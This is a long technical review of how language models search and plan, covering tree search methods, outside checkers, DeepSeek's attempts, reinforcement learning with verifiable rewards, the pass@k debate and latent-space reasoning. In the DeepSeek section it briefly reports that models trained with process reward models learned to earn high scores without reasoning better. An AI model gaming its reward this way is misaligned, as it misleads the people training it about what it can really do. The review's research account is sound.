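Hao and colleagues argue that language models plan badly because they lack an internal model of the world. This is hard to reconcile with their own method, which uses the same LLaMA with a different prompt as the world model. A better explanation is that LLaMA could predict the effect of moving a block when prompted to, but in an ordinary chain of thought it listed moves without working out their effects.

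A simulated outcome can be wrong, and every later step then builds on the mistake. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the simulation with real feedback. The program carries out each candidate action, such as a command on a shopping website, and adds the result to the text before the model scores the state. It combines this score with a measure of how often the model makes the same proposal. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the program includes in later attempts.

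With this method, GPT-4 solved 92.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online store, GPT-3.5 reached an average score of 75.9, which was 22.1 points higher than with ReAct, where the model alternates between reasoning and acting along a single path.

Real feedback helps only where a wrong step does no lasting harm. Zhou and colleagues limited their experiments to tasks in which the program could go back and try something else. A search that made real purchases or sent real emails would leave behind those from every branch it rejected. Feedback in a benchmark can also be more informative than feedback in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues mention that on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the environment gave access to the correct answer, which someone with a genuine question would not have. Even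 with that access, they found that a simple combination of earlier methods did worse than reasoning without any feedback, so the way the program uses feedback also matters.

### The case for outside checkers

All three methods rely at least partly on a language model's evaluation of its own work. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, thinks this is a mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that models checking their own solutions accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones.

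In the crossword experiments in *Tree of Thoughts*, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct answers. One answer was "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 judged to be a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned off the rule that abandons a branch once GPT-4 calls a clue impossible, the program did worse overall. Yet it reached the full solution of four puzzles out of twenty, including three it had not solved with the rule on. The rule saved effort on most puzzles but also cut off some correct solutions.

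In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model generate candidate plans and external critics test them. An outside program returns any problems the critics find to the model, which then generates another plan. At least some of the critics should be sound, meaning that they never approve a plan that breaks the rules. For Blocksworld, a sound critic could be a short program that carries out each move according to the rules and compares the result with the goal. The model can also translate a plan into the format that a critic needs, or help a person complete the description of the task.

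On this view, a correct plan from the loop is no evidence that the model can plan. Kambhampati regards the model as a very good source of ideas, but thinks it takes checking to turn an idea into a plan. This is partly a dispute about words, since someone who drafts a plan and has a colleague check it has still done some planning. But if Kambhampati is right, better self-evaluation prompts will not make a search trustworthy, and effort should go into building checkers. Later experiments have directly tested whether models judge their own options well enough to guide a search.

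The guarantee from a sound critic is also limited to the rules written into it. An approved plan will follow those rules, but it may still fail in practice if they leave something out. The critic also can't ensure that the model will ever propose a plan that follows them. For many tasks, such as planning a good lesson, nobody knows how to write a sound critic. Kambhampati observes that a model can look like as good a judge as any on these tasks, because no sound critic exists to expose its errors.

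Kambhampati's claim that models cannot plan by themselves predates reasoning models, so it needs to be tested again on them. The argument for sound checking does not depend on this claim, because a checker is useful whenever the source of ideas is sometimes wrong.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

Many researchers expected tree search to improve language models as it had improved Go programs. AlphaGo's successors improved by playing with search, training their networks on the results, and searching again with the better networks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's attempt to apply this method while developing its reasoning model R1.

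DeepSeek's researchers had the language model divide its answers into marked steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps. To guide the search, they used a value model, a network trained to estimate how promising an unfinished answer is. They then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

The researchers ran into two difficulties. First, a text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position, so they capped how far the search could extend each state, and the search sometimes got stuck on a decent solution when a better one lay elsewhere. Second, they found it hard to train a value model that was accurate about small steps, and its errors affected every step of the search. Without a better value model, the search did not produce better training data, and the cycle of improvement did not take off.

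DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of a solution for correctness. It found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct. Models in training also learned to earn high scores without reasoning better. DeepSeek instead trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers on problems that a program could check, without prescribing how the model should reason.

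DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their failures do not imply that these methods cannot produce good reasoning models, though people sometimes treat the episode as proof that tree search does not work for language models because R1 was so successful. The researchers also reported that tree search can improve answers when a value model has already been trained, but they could not use it to keep improving the model over repeated rounds. Their account is brief and gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how close they came.

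### Changing how the search divides its effort

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found a different fault, which they could fix. They trained Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, on GSM8K and the Game of 24, along with a value network to score partial solutions. They then ran a standard tree search in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, and accuracy eventually fell as they gave the search more computation.

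In the search trees behind wrong answers, the program had spent most of its effort on a few options it favored early. Standard search commits to a step largely based on how often it has visited that step. A mediocre option that starts well therefore attracts more visits, which then count in its favor. A larger search budget makes the imbalance worse.

Their replacement, ReSCALE, makes the first choice by sequential halving, which works like a knockout competition. Suppose there are eight candidate steps and the program has 24 simulations to use. It gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two each, and the last two get four each. Every round uses eight simulations, so the program can't use up its simulations on one candidate before it has tested the others fairly. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the candidates' starting scores so that the steps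 the model rates highest do not always come first.

| Budget | GSM8K: tokens | Standard search | ReSCALE | Game of 24: tokens | Standard search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the accuracy of standard search fell to 53.6% at the largest budget, while ReSCALE reached 58.4%. Both searches used the same language model and value network, so a weak evaluator alone does not explain the decline. In a separate test, removing the knockout rule lowered ReSCALE's accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. On the Game of 24, standard search declined by only 1.4 points, about the size of the variation between settings, so the evidence there is weaker.

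With ReSCALE, extra search no longer does harm, but it helps little on GSM8K. Going from the small budget to the large one takes roughly ten times as many tokens and adds 3.3 points. At the small budget, standard search scored slightly higher than ReSCALE. Drawing 32 answers and letting the value network choose one scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on the Game of 24. Tree search beat that method by a few points on GSM8K's word problems and by about thirty on the Game of 24, where a bad first step makes the remaining steps fail. Yao and colleagues' results with GPT-4 fit the same pattern. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a stronger model to know whether the pattern still holds.

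### Moving the search into training

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, tried to improve a model by training it on its own searches, which DeepSeek had tried without success. In the usual training method, a model attempts each problem several times from start to finish. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. On a hard problem, every attempt may fail, and the model then learns little. Wu and colleagues instead built a search tree for each problem that the model usually got wrong.

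The method avoids training a value model, the part that had given DeepSeek so much trouble. Every step starts with a value of zero. When a branch ends, a program checks the answer and returns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong or unfinished. The method passes that result back up the branch, giving later steps a larger fraction of it. In a branch of 20 steps, step 5 gets a quarter of the reward and step 20 gets all of it. If no branch succeeds, the method trains the model against the wrong solution it was most confident in.

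Wu and colleagues also changed how the program chooses where to search next. It compares all the open states in the tree and extends the best one, rather than starting from the top each time. Simon and Newell found a very similar procedure efficient in chess but too demanding for human memory.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 61.70% on six sets of mathematics problems after 3,000 steps of the usual training. After 50 more training steps with tree search, it averaged 62.95%. The finished model answers without a tree, so using it takes no extra computation for search.

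Each training step with search took more than six times as long as an ordinary one, so the two methods should be compared by computing time. With about 330 hours on one graphics processor, the usual training reached 61.78% and training with search reached 62.95%. Even with 1,883 hours, the usual training reached only 62.02%. Wu and colleagues' claim of a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the training of the original model is misleading, because their model started from the original one and had already benefited from its 24,000 hours of training.

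The improvement is real but small, and it depended on many details. Wu and colleagues' first, plain version of tree search lowered the model's average below its starting point, to 60.27%. The search helped only after they made several changes to how the method assigns credit to steps. This helps explain DeepSeek's experience, since a reasonable first attempt at the same idea can easily make a model worse. DeepSearch also needs problems whose answers a program can check, and it was tested only on mathematics with a very small model.

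### Where programs run the search in 2026

Researchers now use explicit tree search in two main ways, according to Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. Some run it while a model is answering, commonly for mathematics, writing code that a program can test, operating websites, and answering questions from a collection of documents. Others use it beforehand to find good solutions, then train a model on those solutions or use them to teach a second model to score individual steps. With the second approach, researchers run the search once, and the trained model can then answer with less computation.

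A state in these searches can be a partial solution, as in the Game of 24, or a complete answer, in which case a step consists of criticizing and rewriting it. Using complete answers keeps the tree small, but gives the program less precise information about where a solution went wrong. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues list typical settings of 16 to 128 simulations per problem and depths of 8 to 20 steps.

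Proponents of this view recommend tree search mainly where a program can reliably check the final result. In mathematics and programming, they report typical gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always picking the most likely next token. Some of that gain would probably come from any method that makes more attempts, so comparisons at equal compute matter. For open-ended writing, where nobody can verify an answer, they find that search usually adds little.

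Wei and colleagues also warn against search when the problem is easy, when checking uses up most of the budget, or when the evaluator's scores are only loosely related to correctness. A search finds whatever its evaluator scores highly, so with a loosely related evaluator, a longer search has more chances to find a wrong answer that scores well. In such cases, they suggest drawing a few independent answers and ranking them or taking a vote.

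*MARVEL* (2026), a system that answers technical research questions from a collection of documents, uses a program that runs an ordinary document search for straightforward questions and a Monte Carlo tree search for harder ones. The tree search chooses which sub-questions to look up next and spends more effort on those that seem most promising, because missing an important document in the first lookup would weaken everything that followed.

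## The view that a model can learn to search in its own written reasoning

An outside search program follows rules its designer fixed in advance, such as how long a step is and how many branches to keep. A model that searched in its own chain of thought could decide these things as it went. It would also have its failed attempts in its context, whereas most search programs prompt the model for each branch without showing it the others.

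Generating text token by token allows a model to search in its written reasoning, as the written-out search for a way to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5 showed. The obstacle is that the training text seldom shows the options people rejected.

### What training text leaves out

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem starts with a finite set of points, no three on the same line, and a line through one of them. The line turns clockwise about that point until it meets a second point, then turns about that one, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that some starting line would use every point as a pivot infinitely often.

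The proof is short. If the windmill starts with a line that has about half the points on each side, that split stays the same as the line turns. In each direction, the line must therefore be the one that halves the set. Every point has a halving line through it, so the windmill keeps returning to every point.

Only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found this. Most tried standard tools from geometry and graph theory, which did not work. Those who succeeded first experimented a lot with drawings. None of that appears in the published proof, whose first step looks pointless to anyone who does not already know the rest.

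Xiang and colleagues write the real process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where $q$ is the question, the $z$'s are the exploratory thoughts, the $s$'s are the steps of the finished solution and $a$ is the answer. Training text usually contains $q$, the $s$'s and $a$. For school algebra this does little harm, since following the steps in the textbook is how one solves the problem. For the windmill, a model trained on such text has to produce $s_1$ straight from $q$, which may take as much hidden computation as giving an answer with no working at all.

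Xiang and colleagues call the missing part Meta Chain-of-Thought, and propose training models to write it, first on records of searches and then by rewarding success. Their diagnosis is plausible and agrees with the star-graph experiments, in which a single pass had room for only a few dependent steps. Their evidence from existing models is more indirect. On competition problems, most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. OpenAI's o1 wrote longer ones, and the gap generally grew with difficulty. Search would make solutions longer, but so would many other things.

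### Writing a search tree as one string

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried the first half of that program in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, before Xiang and colleagues proposed it. They used Countdown, with four input numbers and targets from 10 to 100. One problem is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, which a direct solution does in three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18.

A stream of search for the same problem writes out the whole search tree as a string, which a model can learn to predict like any other text. The string begins with the four numbers and the target. It then lists five possible first steps, such as 74 − 44 = 30 and 44 − 36 = 8, and labels each resulting state. The next line records a move to one of those states, and five possible steps from there follow. After thirty such states, the search returns to one that holds 30 and 12, subtracts to get 18, and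 reaches the goal.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote the current state, the goal, the moves between states and the goal checks into the string. They left out the scores that the program used to rank states, so the model has to learn its own way to estimate which states are promising.

They produced 500,000 of these strings with twelve simple search programs, some breadth-first and some depth-first, then trained a 250-million-parameter model on them from scratch. Only 57% of the searches had found the target. They trained a second model of the same design on 500,000 clean, correct solutions. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on clean solutions.

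The clean-solution model's task was harder in one way, because it had to find the whole solution before writing anything. Choosing 74 + 24 first makes sense only if 36 + 44 comes later. It also had just one try, while the other model could write dozens of states before it had to stop. So the result shows that a small model can learn to search in text and benefit from it, but is weaker evidence on whether this is the best use of so many tokens. Gandhi and colleagues stopped at four input numbers because a search over five could run to 60,000 tokens.

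The states the model visited overlapped most with those of one depth-first program, but the overlap score was only 0.57 out of 1, so the model did not simply copy one of the search programs it learned from. Unlike those programs, it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search. It solved slightly fewer problems than the programs did on average.

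Further training helped a little. In one method, a program kept the model's correct attempts at problems, and the model trained on them. After three rounds, it solved about 5 percentage points more of the problems. A form of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, added about 6 points.

The improved models also solved around 36% of 10,000 "previously unsolved" training problems. "Unsolved" here means only that the program that produced the training string had failed, and another of the twelve programs might have succeeded. On 10,000 problems that none of the twelve could solve, the models solved about 4%, a small but real advance beyond the programs they learned from.

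Lehnert and colleagues worked on a similar idea at the same time, with a model called Searchformer. As Gandhi and colleagues describe it, Searchformer learned from records of A*, a classic algorithm that extends the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The aim was to imitate A* closely and then make it more efficient, whereas Stream of Search mixed several strategies in the hope that new ones would appear.

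Like the chess networks that learned from the records of a search, both methods depend on a program that can already search the problem.

### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek's researchers used a training method that needs only a way to check the final answer. They started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trained it to produce R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The training repeats a short cycle, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes in detail.

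The model first writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought. A program then gives each answer a reward, 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong (a smaller rule, about where the reasoning and the answer should go, matters little here). Next, the method compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group of $G$ answers:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

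This number is the answer's advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. Finally, the method adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in answers with positive advantages more likely and every token in the others less likely. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too much at once.

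The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the general approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Search is not an explicit part of the method. But suppose an answer starts badly, contains the word "wait", tries something else and ends correctly. The reward applies to the whole text, so the model becomes more likely to write "wait" in similar places. If answers with second attempts succeed more often than those without, second attempts will become more common.

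That seems to be what happened. Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek's researchers report that the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and explored other approaches, though they had shown it no examples of any of this. At one point in training, its use of "wait" rose suddenly. In an answer from this period about nested square roots, the model interrupts its algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and goes back to the original equation. (Whether such passages amount to a branching search is a separate matter.)

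The claim that nobody taught the model to do this needs two qualifications. First, the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web, including many pages of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that it had therefore seen a lot of written reasoning. Second, the released model, R1, did learn from demonstrations. Its training began with thousands of worked examples, mostly correct answers from R1-Zero rewritten in a natural first-person style. The researchers chose examples that included reflection and verification, and they warn that R1's vivid way of thinking aloud reflects their own design choices, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what reward alone can do.

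### What the model has to bring with it

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, a model that never backtracks should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were initially poor at Countdown. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

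The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, count four habits in the answers: checking a result, backtracking, setting a subgoal, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking. Llama rarely did either, and even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

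They then primed Llama by briefly training it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen habits, and ran the same reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, so the reward favored the habits that helped in this game.

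In control experiments, Llama improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer, as long as the examples showed the habits, so the gain did not come from learning correct solutions. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler left it at 30–35%, so extra tokens alone did not help. Gandhi and colleagues then continued Llama's original training on mathematical web pages that they had filtered and rewritten to bring out the habits. This also let Llama match Qwen, without any Countdown examples.

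This is good evidence that a model's starting habits determine how much it gains from training with reward, at least for small models and one number game. Given this result, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably made backtracking common in a model that already did it occasionally.

### What a base model can do with many tries

Habits are one thing and solutions another. Training might also teach a model to solve problems that were out of its reach. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each try,

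$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and researchers average this over a set of problems.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 tries per problem, though, the base model would have a 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model's chance would average only 50% across the two.

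Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries. In a separate run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

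Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model quicker to find solutions that its base model could already produce, but adds no new ones. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every $k$.

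The training is still useful despite this finding. A high pass@128 helps only if something can pick the right answer out of 128, and someone with a new question has no such checker. A model that gives the right answer on the first try is much more useful to that person than one that gives it somewhere among 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues do dispute the hope that language models will discover new strategies through reward, as AlphaGo's successors did.

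### Replies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that pass@k overstates the ability of base models because it counts correct answers reached by luck. Their concern is justified for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. When they also required the reasoning to be sound, as judged by another language model, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

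They also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning that nobody checks. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers with sound reasoning, and suppose that sound reasoning gives the right result with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for sound reasoning and } \ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for unsound.}$$

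If a fifth of the reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common on average, even though a correct answer reached by luck still earns a full reward.

Luck does not explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school math problems it solved, and 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. On hard AIME problems, the figure was five out of six. Guessing almost never produces a correct program, yet the base models caught up with the trained models on programming too. The evidence on programming is mixed, however, since Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer set of problems.

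A different reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on more kinds of task, and reported new patterns of reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Ordinary benchmarks cannot settle the matter, because many base models already solve nearly all of the problems in them within 1,024 tries, which leaves no room for improvement. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore started with 53,682 competition problems and kept 181 that at least one small model failed 1,024 times, including 41 that every base model they tried failed. Nvidia's model did poorly on these problems, as did other models trained by reinforcement learning.

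This is evidence that longer training is not a complete answer, but the test was very hard for such a small model. The researchers had chosen the problems partly because a larger model had failed them 16 times in a row.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction between finding old solutions faster and finding new ones. In a long chain of reasoning, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right half the time completes twenty steps about once in a million tries. If training raises each step to 90%, it completes them 12% of the time. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, and the base model could have written any of its solutions, but in practice no one would have seen it solve the problem. This seems the most sensible way to think about the dispute, because whether a solution was "already there" depends on how many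 tries one counts.

### What work in 2026 has confirmed

Later experiments have repeatedly confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes answers less varied. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found out where the variety is lost. They used Countdown because a program can list every solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can start with 4 × 7, 4 × 9, or another combination beginning with 5, 7 or 9. They grouped the solutions by first number and operation, and recorded how many solutions a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model found during training.

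| Training step | Correct in one try | Correct in 256 tries | Share of all solutions found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Between steps 50 and 275, the model became over five times as likely to solve a problem in one try, while the share of solutions it could find fell by two thirds. (The base model's low scores partly reflect its trouble with the answer format, so step 50 is the fairer starting point.)

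The model had mostly stopped making certain first moves. Training changed the probabilities of tokens before the first calculation 16 times as much, on average, as those of tokens after it. When Zhou and Li wrote a neglected first number and operation for the model, its rate of finishing with a solution of that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help at step 50, the rate had been 11.3%. So training had made the model better at completing such solutions, although it had mostly stopped starting them.

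Deliberate search needs several different first moves, but the reward favors whichever one has worked most often. Zhou and Li partly reversed this narrowing by blending some layers of the late model with those from step 50, which raised the share of solutions found by 37% with no loss of accuracy. They also found that the narrowing is avoidable, since a model trained on demonstrations kept more than twice the coverage.

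The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve, has held up less well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times. Some of them became solvable early in ordinary training, but the overall score still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

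Their explanation starts from the number of answers sampled in training, usually about eight per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance on each try is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still make the answers more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of this loss.

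Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems where none of the eight answers was correct. With this method, pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks, and accuracy in one try still rose. But the gains in pass@256 were tiny on three of the benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more of the test's thirty problems.

When every answer to a problem fails, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. Wu and colleagues built search trees to overcome this obstacle. Chen and colleagues instead gave wrong answers a negative reward, which pushes the model away from what it has been trying. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier versions of the task also works. By succeeding on those, a model learned enough to start solving the hard version.

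A third way is to train the model on solutions written by a stronger one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 tries, and had a teacher model write solutions to about twenty of them. They instructed the teacher to reflect on its reasoning and explore several paths. They trained the model briefly on these solutions, then with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole procedure three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

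This is the largest gain of the three, and it depends on demonstrations. It fits what Gandhi and colleagues found with Llama and Yue and colleagues found with distillation. A few examples can supply moves that a model would rarely make by chance, and reward then makes those moves reliable. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) applies the same idea at an earlier stage, by finding the points in an answer where reinforcement learning fails and giving the base model more related training text.

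The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar middle position as the current consensus, in which reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behavior on problems just beyond its ability. Evidence from inside the models so far suggests modest changes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed which outputs a model tended to produce but did not reshape how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

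Nearly all these comparisons use open models with at most 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion, and R1-Zero was trained on about 5 million sampled answers, compared with roughly 1.1 million in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The test also requires access to the base model, which most developers of closed models do not release. The test therefore cannot show whether today's strongest models have learned to solve problems that their base models never would.

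## The view that the loop should run in the model's hidden states

Searching in a chain of thought is slow, and Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that it is also wasteful. Most tokens in a line of reasoning only make the text fluent, and a few depend on hard decisions, yet a model uses nearly the same amount of computation for each token.

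Writing also forces the model to commit to a choice. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 4-by-4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. A later cell can only hold 3, which leaves 1 for the first cell. A model that fills in the cells in order must choose a number for the first cell before it has written anything about the later one.

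Later passes can use numbers stored from earlier passes, but each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The last layer's output therefore reaches the first layer of the next pass only as a token. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits, whereas a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers and might represent several options at once.

Supporters of this view want to pass the model's hidden states on directly. Looped models repeat some of their layers while processing a single token. Continuous thought uses the last layer's output at one position as the input at the next.

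### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, which they named Huginn. It has three parts. Two opening layers, $P$, turn the text $x$ into numbers $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then runs $r$ times, and two closing layers, $C$, produce the probabilities $p$ for the next token:

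$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The initial state $s_0$ consists of random numbers, and each loop turns the previous state into a new one. The block also receives $e$ in every loop, so it always has the question available. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32. One early attempt failed because the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32. The final version, trained on 800 billion tokens, used the loops. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on four multiple-choice tests where guessing would score 25.

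| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Scores on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, level off after eight loops, while scores on the harder tests continue to improve. On GSM8K's word problems, where the model also wrote out its working, it solved none with one loop and up to 42% with 32 loops.

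Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, it solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved about 10%. The two had the same number of parameters, but the looped one did far more computation per token. The comparison therefore shows that looping helps, but it doesn't show that looping is the best use of the extra computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have. OLMo-2-7B, an ordinary model with twice Huginn's parameters and five times its training text, solved 67% of GSM8K.

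Looping makes it easy to spend more computation on harder tokens. Geiping and colleagues stopped the loop when another pass barely changed the predicted probabilities. The model then ran 3.5 more loops on average on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Stopping this way hardly changed its score on a test of conversation.

### Feeding the hidden state back as input

Shibo Hao, who had earlier led the work on Reasoning via Planning, developed a method called Coconut with colleagues. The name is short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading a question, the model enters a latent mode, in which it uses the last layer's output at the current position, $h_t$, as the input at the next position, in place of the vector for a written token. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, it returns to writing.

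Nobody can write out correct continuous thoughts for a model to copy, so Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages. It first learned from ordinary written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage, they trained the model only to predict the remaining text.

The main test was ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, if Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? The real puzzles have many more categories and dead ends, and take up to six steps to solve.

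To see what a continuous thought contained, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to writing early and looked at the probabilities it gave to possible next words. In one puzzle, the model had four possible first steps. After one thought, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different first step. They concluded that the model keeps several branches open and gradually drops the bad ones, much like a breadth-first search.

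The accuracy figures, in percent, support only part of this account. All the models started from GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Training on answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
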